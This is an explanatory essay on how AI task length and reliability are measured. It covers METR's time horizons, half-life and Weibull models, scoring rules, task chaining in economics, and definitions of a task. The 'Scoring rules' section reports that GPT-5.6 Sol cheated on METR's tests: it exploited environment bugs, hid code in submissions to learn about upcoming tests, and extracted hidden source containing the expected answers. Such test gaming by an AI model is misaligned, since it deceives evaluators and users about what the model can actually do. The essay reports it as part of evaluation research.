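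According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, professionals with about five years' experience attempt most of the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes two hours and another eight, it counts as a four-hour task. If nobody has completed the task, a researcher usually estimates the time. METR (2026) had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

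Each model attempts every task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. For a task that takes people a time $t$, the model's chance of success is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $h$ is the 50 per cent horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At 80 per cent, $(t/h)^{\beta}$ must equal $1/4$, so the 80 per cent horizon is

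$$t_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes, which implies that $\beta$ is about 0.58. The curve is shallow, so halving the length of a task at the 50 per cent horizon raises the chance of success only to 60 per cent.

Because one curve has to fit tasks of all lengths, failures on very short tasks affect the estimate for long ones. METR (2026) changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The model's 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though this only improved its record, while its 80 per cent horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

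### The newest values

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Time Horizon 1.1 has few of those left for the best models, and none of its tasks takes longer than 30 hours.

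Estimates below that limit are also uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file. When METR left out publicly available tasks, the estimate for Opus 4.6 dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of RE-Bench. The change of suite raised GPT-5's estimated horizon from 138 to 214 minutes.

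The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80 per cent of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The longest listed times are probably overestimates, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated.

METR published a new version of its task suite in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the new suite, which includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a human about one working week. That figure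 is second-hand, and a one-week horizon on the new suite is not directly comparable with a 16-hour horizon on the old one.

### A constant chance of failure per minute

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) tried to explain the first horizons by proposing that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. This is the $p^n$ model with equal segments of human working time as the steps.

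The chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, much as a radioactive sample loses half its atoms in each half-life. That amount is the 50 per cent horizon $h$, so

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

A model with a one-hour horizon would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6 per cent of four-hour tasks. To find the 80 per cent horizon, set the right-hand side to 0.8 and take logarithms:

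$$\frac{t_{80}}{h} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32.$$

Opus 4.5 has a 50 per cent horizon of 289 minutes on the original suite, which predicts an 80 per cent horizon of about 93 minutes. METR found an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes, less than a third of that. The table adds three results from the newer suite, using Metavert's rounded figures.

| Model and suite | 50% horizon (min) | Predicted 80% horizon (min) | METR's 80% horizon (min) | METR's 80% horizon divided by its 50% horizon |
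|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, original suite | 289 | 93 | 27 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Time Horizon 1.1 | 294 | 95 | 49 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2, Time Horizon 1.1 | 354 | 114 | 66 | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Time Horizon 1.1 | 720 | 232 | 70 | 0.10 |

The prediction is too high every time. One model's result would not be enough to reject the hypothesis, since the 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.5's 80 per cent horizon on the newer suite is 21 to 105 minutes, which includes the predicted 95 minutes. Part of the original gap came from a fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026. The mistake had made all the curves too shallow, which lowered the 80 per cent horizons.

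The hypothesis, like the $p^n$ model, does not account for recovery from mistakes. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's description of its tasks as mostly "unpunishing", meaning few of them penalise a single mistake heavily. The chance of failure per minute is therefore at best the chance of an error the agent never repairs.

### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

The gap could appear even if Ord's rule held exactly for every task, provided some tasks were much harder for the model than others of the same length. Suppose a quarter of the tasks at every length are hard, with a half-life of 16 minutes, and the rest are easy, with a half-life of 500 minutes. The model then completes 31 per cent of the hard 27-minute tasks and 96 per cent of the easy ones, or 80 per cent overall. At 289 minutes it completes almost none of the hard tasks and 67 per cent of the easy ones, or 50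 per cent overall. These lengths match the 80 and 50 per cent horizons METR found for Opus 4.5 on the original suite.

METR's repeated runs of the same tasks show that difficulty does vary this much. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50 per cent chance of success on every task, it would be expected to succeed in all six attempts on only one task in 64. A 50 per cent horizon therefore partly reflects how many tasks a model can do at all, and repeating a failed attempt often doesn't help.

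Errors in the human times have a similar effect, since a task listed at 30 minutes may take 90. METR very roughly estimates that correcting for this noise would lower the best models' 50 per cent horizons by about 30 per cent and raise their 80 per cent horizons by about 20 per cent. For Opus 4.5 on the original suite, this correction would raise the ratio of the 80 per cent horizon to the 50 per cent horizon from 0.09 to 0.16, which is still half of what a constant failure rate predicts.

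Ord withdrew the constant rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. This standard curve from the study of survival times has one more parameter, $k$:

$$P(\text{success}) = e^{-(\lambda t)^k}.$$

With $k = 1$ it is the half-life model, and with $k$ below 1 the failure rate per minute declines as $t$ increases. Hamilton found that $k$ was significantly below 1 for every model, and mostly about 0.6. The ratio of the 80 per cent horizon to the 50 per cent horizon becomes $0.32^{1/k}$, or about 0.15 for $k = 0.6$. That predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 44 minutes for Opus 4.5 on either suite, which is much closer to METR's values of 27 and 49 minutes than the half-life model's prediction. Ord had expected the large gap between Opus 4.5's two horizons to come with an unusually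 low $k$, and was still puzzled that it did not.

Despite Ord's title, these data do not show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, because METR records whether an attempt passed but not when it went wrong. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the failure rate is constant within each task, but a curve fitted to all the tasks together would still have $k$ below 1. The error rate within a task could even rise, as it did in the running sums, without the rise showing up in the average.

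Hamilton estimated a $k$ of about 0.37 for people. A person with the same 50 per cent horizon as a model would therefore do better than the model on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

The choice of curve matters most at high success rates. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a success rate of 50 per cent is a low bar and that nobody has data at 95 or 99 per cent. If the 50 per cent horizon is 289 minutes, the 99 per cent horizon is about four minutes under the half-life model but 15 seconds under a Weibull curve with $k = 0.6$. METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord reports that the two curves' 99 per cent horizons can differ by a factor of 20, and he calls these horizons "deeply uncertain". METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could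 distort the result.

### Scoring rules

A success rate also depends on what the scorer accepts as success. METR (2026) faced this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about upcoming tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

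Suppose a model attempts a task eight times, with two honest successes, three cheats and three ordinary failures. The table shows its success rate on that task under each scoring rule, beside the horizons METR calculated for GPT-5.6 Sol under the same rules.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 2 of 8 (25%) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
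| Discard the attempt | 2 of 5 (40%) | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as success | 5 of 8 (63%) | Over 270 | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This suits a customer who wants working software, since passing the tests is only evidence that the software works. But it may underestimate a model's ability, because a model that cheats might also have been able to do the work honestly. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating removes that bias, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. How much a model cheats can also depend on how the instructions are worded. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

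All three rules leave open how to score work that is partly right. OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks for agents, can be scored by full completion or by partial credit, and the two scores are not comparable. A model that gets each part of a ten-part task right 90 per cent of the time has a partial-credit score of 90 per cent. It completes the whole task 35 per cent of the time if its errors are independent, but 90 per cent of the time if they all fall in the same tenth of its attempts. Converting a partial-credit score into a completion rate therefore requires knowing how the errors cluster.

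A stricter rule counts a task as done only if every repeated attempt succeeds. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's result that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of questions correctly on all five attempts in a test of financial and other data questions. Its average accuracy on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5 per cent, if it always failed the other questions, to 92.5 per cent, if it failed each of them only once. A legal benchmark in the same report gives zero for any submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation. A lawyer could not file such a document even if the rest of it were excellent.

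The UK's AI Security Institute tests hacking ability on simulated computer networks, one of which requires an attack of 32 steps. The average number of steps completed shows progress well before any model can finish, but it does not show how often a model finishes. One model might complete all 32 steps in half its attempts and none in the others, while a second always stops after 16. Both average 16 steps, but their completion rates are 50 per cent and zero. If every step has the same success rate, raising that rate from 95 to 98 per cent increases the average from about 15 steps to 23, and the completion rate from 19 to 52 per cent.

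Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed a newer network in all 12 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Sol could have stopped at the first obstacle or just before the end and still scored zero. Astra's 12 successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

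Automatic scoring can miss faults that a person would notice. METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it with a program. For the November version, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met its standard for employees.

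### One long task or a bundle

METR wants each task to be a coherent unit that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces. It would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or model calls could work on them in parallel. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

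Without the rule, bundles would distort the horizon. Suppose a suite listed sixteen independent one-hour problems as a single 16-hour task and required every answer to be right. A model that solves 99.9 per cent of one-hour problems would pass 98 per cent of the time, so its horizon would seem to be well over 16 hours, although it had never worked on anything longer than an hour. A model that solves half of the problems would pass once in 65,536 attempts, but would still get eight answers right on average, which may be enough for a customer.

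A coherent 16-hour task also has parts, and the reliability figure depends on the size of the part being measured. If a model completes the task half the time, its reliability is 50 per cent per task. If the task is treated as sixteen one-hour parts that must all succeed, the same result means 95.8 per cent per part. Divided into 960 one-minute parts, it means 99.93 per cent per part. Both "over 99.9 per cent reliability" and "fails every other time" could therefore describe the same model.

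Dividing a task into parts helps in practice only if somebody can check the parts. If a perfect check follows each hour of work, the model may retry a failed hour once, and failures are independent, success on the whole task rises from 50 to 97 per cent. With a single check at the end and one retry of the whole task, success rises to 75 per cent. A debugging job may have no test that shows, three hours in, whether the work so far is sound. Retrying would not help at all on tasks like those that GPT-5 always failed.

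Whether a task can be split also depends on what people know about it. Someone who knows the strategy for the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi could share the moves among thousands of people, even though each move starts from the position that the last one left. They can work out any position in advance, as Meyerson and colleagues did to test single moves. The puzzle would take one person about 291 hours at one second per move, but the fact that their small model solved it without errors isn't evidence that the model could do 291 hours of debugging.

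The number of hours also depends on who does the work. METR's professionals start without knowledge of the project, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites estimates that an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. At that speed, a 16-hour task could take as little as about an hour and a half. Witkin also criticises METR for using a very small and biased sample of people.

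Naam compares METR's benchmark with data from inside AI companies. He finds that on real work, models succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. The horizons he extrapolates from the benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. A tenfold difference in human speed would still leave the benchmark horizons three to four times as long.

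Some of that gap may come from the way companies divide work. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks, and that their goals can change while people work on them. METR removes most of these connections when it writes a self-contained task. An employee who asks a model for a 16-minute change to a program may leave out the conversations and earlier decisions that determine whether the change is right, and the recorded 16 minutes do not include the time spent learning them.

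## When a chain of steps becomes one task at work

METR decides what counts as one task before it times anyone. Economists who study automation usually start from a ready-made list of tasks too, and ask which of them AI could take over. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, start from smaller units. In their economic model, production is a fixed sequence of steps, and a task is any block of neighbouring steps that a worker handles as one piece of work. Firms choose the blocks that cost least, so the same steps can form different tasks as AI improves. (The examples and figures here come from the paper's version of February 2026, which they have since revised.)

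### Where a person checks

A firm can have each step done in one of three ways. A person can do it without AI. AI can do it and a person can check the result before the next step begins, which Demirer and colleagues call augmentation. Or AI can do it and pass the result unchecked to another AI step, which they call automation. An AI chain is an unbroken run of AI steps in which a person checks only the last step's result.

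Their example is a data scientist whose job has five steps.

| Step | Work | Who does it | What the data scientist does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Define the business question | Person | All of it |
| 2 | Find and fetch the data | AI, unchecked | Nothing |
| 3 | Build the analysis | AI, unchecked | Nothing |
| 4 | Draft the report | AI, checked | Requests the report and checks it |
| 5 | Present the findings | Person | All of it |

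The data scientist now has three tasks: defining the question, getting a report and presenting it. If she also checked the data before the analysis began, she would have four, although AI would still do the same three steps. In this model, a job has one task for every step a person does by hand and one for every check.

### One check or three

Let $t_i$ be the time a person needs to request and check one attempt at step $i$, and $q_i$ the probability that the attempt succeeds. If it fails, the person tries again. This takes $1/q_i$ attempts on average, so the expected time is $t_i/q_i$. In a chain from step $a$ to step $b$, the person requests and checks only step $b$, but every step has to succeed:

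$$P(\text{chain succeeds}) = q_a q_{a+1}\cdots q_b, \qquad \text{expected time} = \frac{t_b}{q_a q_{a+1}\cdots q_b}.$$

The product is the $p^n$ model with a separate rate for each step. Here a failure leads to another attempt instead of ruining the result, so an unreliable chain is slow but still produces correct work.

Suppose each of steps 2 to 4 takes the data scientist 30 minutes by hand, or 10 minutes to request from AI and check. AI fetches the right data and drafts a good report, each 90 per cent of the time. The table gives the expected minutes for all three steps, depending on how well AI does the analysis.

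| AI's success rate on the analysis | Check all three steps | Check only the report | Do the analysis by hand, check the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33.3 | 13.7 | 52.2 |
| 30% | 55.6 | 41.2 | 52.2 |
| 20% | 72.2 | 61.7 | 52.2 |

When each of the three steps succeeds 90 per cent of the time, a single check takes less than half as long as three, even though more than a quarter of the attempts fail. The steps need not be very reliable for a single check to be quicker. If all three have the same success rate and take equally long to check, that rate has to be above 58 per cent. For a chain of ten steps, it has to be above 77 per cent.

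At 20 per cent, the analysis causes so many repeated attempts that the data scientist saves time by doing it herself. It should therefore break the chain into two parts, each with its own check.

At 30 per cent, the analysis alone would take 33 minutes with AI and 30 by hand, so a person would do it if each step were considered separately. But doing it by hand also means checking the data separately, which makes the whole job 11 minutes longer than the chain. Economists usually expect each piece of work to go to whoever has a comparative advantage in it. Demirer and colleagues show that this rule can fail when AI steps form chains, because adding a neighbouring step to a chain requires no further check.

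### The same steps in a different order

The order of easy and hard steps therefore affects how long a job takes. In one of their examples, every step takes five units of time to do by hand, or one unit to request from AI and check. Half the steps are easy, and AI always succeeds at them. It succeeds at the hard ones only 10 per cent of the time, so a person should do those. If ten steps alternate between easy and hard, the five easy ones need five separate checks, and the job takes $5 + 25 = 30$ units. If the easy steps all come first, they form one chain with one check, and the job takes $1 + 25 = 26$ units.

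Demirer and colleagues expect a similar difference between lecturing and tutoring. A lecturer does background research, drafts slides and writes examples in one block, which AI could do as a chain. A tutor does similar work between questions to a student, so AI's part comes in short pieces.

For a single worker with a fixed job and wage, a short calculation finds the quickest arrangement. Let $C_k$ be the least time for the first $k$ steps, with $C_0 = 0$, and let $h_k$ be the time that step $k$ takes by hand. The worker either does step $k$ by hand or checks it as the end of a chain that began after some earlier step $j$, so

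$$C_k = \min\left\{C_{k-1} + h_k,\;\; \min_{j<k}\left(C_j + \frac{t_k}{q_{j+1}\cdots q_k}\right)\right\}.$$

A job with 25 steps has about 20 billion possible arrangements, but this formula finds the best one by comparing 350 options. A programmer could use it to decide where a person should review the output of a pipeline, given measured success rates for the steps.

### Small improvements and sudden changes

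To study progress in AI, Demirer and colleagues write each step's success rate as $q_i = \alpha^{d_i}$, where $d_i$ is the step's difficulty for AI and $\alpha$ is the AI's general quality. Difficulties add up along a chain, so a chain with total difficulty 7 succeeds with probability $\alpha^7$.

Their example has two steps. A skilled worker with a wage of 5 per unit of time does the first step in one unit and needs another to hand the work over. A less skilled worker with a wage of 2 does the second step in four units by hand, or in one unit per attempt with AI. The first step has difficulty 6 and the second has difficulty 1. Three arrangements matter:

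- Both workers work by hand, at a cost of $5 \times 2 + 2 \times 4 = 18$.
- AI does the second step and the less skilled worker checks it, at a cost of $10 + 2/\alpha$.
- AI does both steps as a chain and the less skilled worker checks only the second, at a cost of $2/\alpha^7$.

| AI quality $\alpha$ | By hand | AI for the second step | One chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 | 14.0 | 256 |
| 0.7 | 18 | 12.9 | 24.3 |
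| 0.8 | 18 | 12.5 | 9.5 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 12.2 | 4.2 |

Below 0.25, AI is not worth using. Between 0.25 and about 0.77, the firm uses it for the second step, and each improvement in the AI saves a little more. At about 0.77, the chain becomes the cheapest option, so the two tasks become one and the firm no longer needs the skilled worker. Both arrangements cost the same at that point, so the cost does not jump, but it falls much faster as the AI improves further.

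When $\alpha$ is 0.77, AI still fails at the skilled step about four times in five. The less skilled worker would have to notice every failure from the result of the next step, without being skilled enough to do the failed step themselves. The firm's saving depends more on the worker catching these failures than on anything else in the example.

Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) collected more than 17,000 evaluations of AI by workers, covering over 3,000 separate text-based tasks from their own occupations. They found that AI improved gradually, with little evidence of sudden surges. This is consistent with the chaining model, in which $\alpha$ also rises gradually and only the arrangement of the work changes suddenly, which the evaluations did not test. Firms with different workflows would reach their thresholds at different times, so these rearrangements could be abrupt at each firm and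 still look gradual across an economy.

### Steps that raise each other's value

The idea that one bad step can spoil everything is much older in economics. Michael Kremer proposed the O-ring model of production in 1993 and named it after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the simplest form of the model, the value of the output is proportional to the product of the qualities of all the steps, so improving one step is worth more when the others are good. If four steps each have a quality of 0.9, their product is 0.66, and if each has a quality of 0.99, it is 0.96. The same improvement to a fifth step is therefore worth about 46% more in the second case.

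David Autor applied this to automation in 2015, arguing that when machines make some steps cheaper or more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable (quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work*, 2022). In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas gives the example of a cook who follows most of the steps of a recipe but not all of them, leaving an unfinished dish that nobody would pay for.

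Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, also account for the worker's limited time. Someone who divides ten hours equally among five tasks spends two hours on each. If a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend two and a half hours on each of the other four and do them better. Because the qualities of the tasks multiply, this also raises the value of the machine's work. Automating one task therefore changes what a firm gains from automating another, and firms may have to automate several tasks together or none, even if the machines improve smoothly. Automation can raise a worker's income as long as some tasks still need a person.

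Both models predict sudden changes, but for different reasons. In *O-Ring Automation*, tasks affect each other through the worker's time, so it doesn't matter which tasks are neighbours. In the chaining model, steps affect each other because a firm saves a check by joining neighbouring ones, so changing the order can change the result. A weak step lowers the value of the product in an O-ring model, but requires more attempts in the chaining model.

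### Lists of tasks and scores for exposure

Most studies of AI and jobs use O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks of each occupation. Researchers score each task for exposure, which is roughly whether AI could do it or speed it up a lot, and then add up the scores. Demirer and colleagues label a task directly exposed if a language model can at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. A second label covers tasks that would meet this standard only with additional software.

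O*NET lists 25 tasks each for history teachers, sales engineers and supervisors of firefighters, and 32 per cent of the tasks in each occupation are directly exposed to AI. The three therefore get the same simple exposure score, whether their exposed tasks come in one block or are spread through the job. Gans and Goldfarb object that adding up scores this way overstates how many workers AI will displace when tasks depend on each other. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay from the American think tank EIG, accepts scores for single tasks but objects to treating a job as a checklist and crossing off the exposed tasks, since the rest of the job may grow or change.

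To test the chaining model, Demirer and colleagues treated each of about 18,000 O*NET tasks in 872 occupations as a step. They counted a task as done by AI if Anthropic had matched conversations with its model Claude to it, which was true of 2,347 tasks, and treated the rest as manual. O*NET does not give the order of the tasks, so they asked GPT-5-mini to put each occupation's tasks in the most sensible sequence. Ten other prompts gave similar sequences, with an average rank correlation of 0.6, which means two prompts typically agree on the order of about four in five pairs of tasks.

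They first looked at whether AI steps come in runs. The average run was 1.45 steps long, with 2.10 runs per occupation. When they shuffled the order of the tasks or randomly reassigned the AI labels, 1,000 times each, the runs were shorter and more numerous, so the grouping is not due to chance. But with an average of 1.45, at least 55 per cent of runs must be a single step rather than a chain.

A further test examined whether AI does less of the work when exposed steps are scattered. It used an index equal to the number of tasks that would remain if all neighbouring exposed steps merged, divided by the number of steps. If two neighbouring steps out of five are exposed, four tasks remain and the index is 0.8. When both kinds of exposure were counted, the share of steps done by AI was 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points lower for each 0.1 increase in the index. When only directly exposed steps were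 counted, there was no significant effect.

The significant result is hard to interpret because the regression controls only for the share of directly exposed steps. For example, two ten-step jobs might each have two neighbouring steps that are directly exposed, but in one job the next three steps are exposed with additional software. That job has an index of 0.6 and the other has 0.9, although the regression treats their exposure as equal. A low index may therefore partly reflect how much of the job AI can do, rather than how close together the exposed steps are.

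The best evidence comes from comparing similar steps in different occupations. O*NET groups its tasks into broader work activities, and Demirer and colleagues compared 10,708 tasks whose activities occur in more than one occupation. The table shows how many percentage points more likely AI is to do a step when it also does a nearby one.

| Comparison | Step before | Step after | Two steps before | Two steps after |
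|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 12 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Within broad occupation groups | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Within the same work activity | 5 | 4 | −1 | 0 |

Only the effects of immediate neighbours remain significant in the stricter comparisons. If people in some occupations simply used Claude for everything, steps two places away should also have shown an effect. The pattern could also arise if GPT-5-mini put similar tasks, such as several kinds of writing, next to each other and AI does them all because it is good at writing. Demirer and colleagues do not claim that the relationships are causal.

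None of these data record where a person checked the work. Anthropic's labels describe how people used Claude within a conversation, and some steps labelled as automated come just before a manual step, which the model does not allow. The researchers therefore merged the two AI labels. Their tests show that AI steps tend to occur next to each other, but do not show that one step's output went to the next without a person checking it.

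### Failures that nobody sees

The cost formula assumes that the person notices every failure, but a report can read well even when the data behind it are wrong. Suppose, as before, that AI succeeds at each of the three steps 90 per cent of the time, and that any check misses a fifth of the errors in the step just finished. With three checks, about 6 per cent of the accepted reports contain an error. With a single check of the final report, which also misses half of the errors from earlier steps, the figure is about 13 per cent. The expected time with a single check falls from 13.7 to 11.9 minutes because the data scientist accepts some bad reports instead of asking for another attempt, and a firm that measured only time would count this as an improvement.

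The formula also assumes that checking a report takes the same time however many steps AI did before it. The check will take longer if the data scientist has to trace the figures back to their sources. With 90 per cent success at each step, the final check could grow from 10 minutes to about 24 before the chain stopped being quicker than three separate checks.

Retrying also doesn't help when AI can never do the analysis, as with the METR tasks that GPT-5 failed every time. A worker would eventually stop and do the step by hand, which the formula doesn't account for.

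Real work also does not always follow a fixed order. A draft report may show that the question was badly chosen, so the data scientist has to go back to step 1. The economic model has no such loops, and it does not allow steps to appear or disappear when AI is introduced.

The model takes the steps as given, so it explains how steps combine into tasks but not what makes something one step. Dividing a step within a chain leaves the product unchanged, as in the $p^n$ model, but it matters for the tests on O*NET. If the database listed one AI task as three neighbouring ones, the same work would appear as a run of three steps instead of one.

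## Competing accounts of what makes something a single task

Economists, programmers, benchmark designers and researchers who study the inside of models all have to count tasks, but they use different rules.

The five accounts below can be compared using one example. A tenant asks a housing association, "Can I keep a dog in my flat?" According to the association's documents, she can if she has written consent. A pipeline finds this answer in three stages. One language model call turns the question into search queries, a search engine returns the matching clauses, and another call writes an answer from the question and the clauses. The accounts' proponents did not discuss this case, so the task counts given for it are inferences from their rules.

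### Where somebody can judge an output

Some software developers define a task as a mapping from possible inputs to possible outputs, together with criteria for judging the outputs. The tenant's request can be a single task under this definition, with accuracy, relevance and brevity as the criteria. The definition can also exclude some inputs, such as questions about a neighbour's parking. But each of the three stages has its own inputs and outputs, so the request can equally be three tasks.

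The better division depends on what the developers can judge. If they have a working search engine and a guide to its use, they can mark a query as good or bad without waiting for the final answer. They have more reason to treat the request as one task if they have only experts' marks on finished answers and can train the whole system on them. The best boundaries between tasks can therefore change as training methods improve.

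Some developers prefer to divide a system into tasks rather than into prompts, tools and models. They point out that "the search returned the wrong clause" identifies a fault, while "the prompt was bad" often does not, because a better model might have handled the same prompt. They also expect to be able to replace whatever performs a task, as long as the replacement scores well.

That expectation is too optimistic if the criteria leave out something the next stage needs. In the dated-letters example, a prompt that found dates better made the pipeline worse because it wrote them day first. A defender of this account could reply that finding a date and finding a date in month-first form are different tasks, and that the programmer tested the wrong one. The reply is consistent, but it means developers may discover the right boundary between tasks only after a failure.

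### What a prompt locates

Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argued in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* that the examples in a prompt often help a model locate a task it learned in training, rather than teaching it a new one. A few translated sentences are not enough to learn French from, so a model that translates well when given them must have already learned to translate in training.

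If so, a prompt that names the task clearly should work about as well without examples. Reynolds and McDonell tested this with two GPT-3 models on French-to-English translation. The scores are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations.

| Prompt | Examples | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
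| Names of the two languages, each with a colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Names of the two languages, each with a colon | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Names of the two languages, each with a colon | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Announcement of a masterful translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |
| OpenAI's published result | 64 | 36.4 | 38.3 |

With the larger model, a prompt that only named the languages did better than one with ten examples in OpenAI's format. Adding a single example to the short prompt made it worse, because GPT-3 treated the example as part of a continuing story. The evidence is limited, though. Reynolds and McDonell give figures only for translation, and the smaller model did slightly better with OpenAI's ten examples than with the short prompt. No prompt without examples came close to OpenAI's published score with 64 examples, a test that Reynolds and McDonell could not repeat.

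Li, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, tested the idea that a prompt can only locate tasks a model learned in training. They took ordinary classification tasks, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative, and replaced the labels with arbitrary words, such as "lamp" for positive and "river" for negative. The model had almost certainly not met these tasks in training, so if the idea were right, LLaMA2, an open-weight model from 2023, should have done no better than chance. The largest version was near chance with few examples, but with more it scored above 80 per cent, and on two of the three datasets it matched its results with normal labels.

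They then kept the labels and replaced the words in the reviews according to a fixed rule. The examples still contained enough information to learn from, since a simple statistical classifier scored about 50 per cent on them, compared with 41 for guessing. LLaMA2 stayed at or below chance however many examples it received. Li, Hou and colleagues concluded that it was not learning from scratch either. But a classifier that beats guessing by only nine points is a weak basis for comparison, and the result may show only that LLaMA2 learns badly from scrambled text.

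Their own explanation is that a prompt can select several learned tasks and combine them, in this case judging a review and then substituting a word. LLaMA2 tended to do better on the altered task when it did better on the substitution alone, but the correlation was modest, between 0.34 and 0.42. It also learned natural substitutions more easily than random ones. On a dataset with many classes, it scored 96 per cent when synonyms replaced the labels and 60 per cent when random words did.

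By this account, the tenant's question is one task for a recent model that answers questions from documents on request, but two for a model that has learned only to pick out passages and to rephrase text. The count depends on the model, which fits nostalgebraist's idea of dividing a goal until each piece is easy enough for a prompt. But if models can combine what they have learned, someone still has to say which tasks count as simple, and Li, Hou and colleagues take a set of simple tasks as given.

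### Four things that have to match

Benchmark designers need to know when two questions test the same thing. Alam (2026), in *Trace*, gives an explicit rule for a collection of computer-generated visual puzzles. A task has four components,

$$T = (S, P, Y, C).$$

$S$ is the scene, meaning the kinds of objects, relations and layout a picture can contain. $P$ is the program that computes the answer, $Y$ is the answer format, and $C$ is the scoring rule. Two candidates are the same task only if all four match, though they may differ in literal details such as a colour or category.

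Alam covers only visual tasks. The right-hand column below extends the rule to questions about the housing association's letters.

| Change to a visual task | Alam's verdict | Similar change to a question about letters |
|---|---|---|
| Different colours or layout | Same task | A different typeface |
| More items, or other values | Same task | More letters, or other dates |
| Smallest spread instead of largest | Same task, different query | The earliest letter about pets instead of the latest |
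| Count by shape and colour instead of shape | New task | Count letters about pets from this year instead of all letters about pets |
| Count items with either property instead of both | New task | Count letters about pets or noise instead of pets and noise |
| Same kind of computation in another scene | New task | Use a spreadsheet of complaints instead of letters |

How tasks are counted affects both training and scores. *Trace* contains 1,000 tasks, but 317 of them have more than one variant, for a total of 1,475 variants. Alam picks a task at random, then one of its variants. If every variant counted as a separate task, a task with five variants would be picked 3.4 times as often as it is now. Counting variants separately would also change average scores. A model that scores 90 per cent on one task and 30 per cent on another averages 60 per cent, but if the easier task has four variants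 and each counts separately, the average is 78 per cent.

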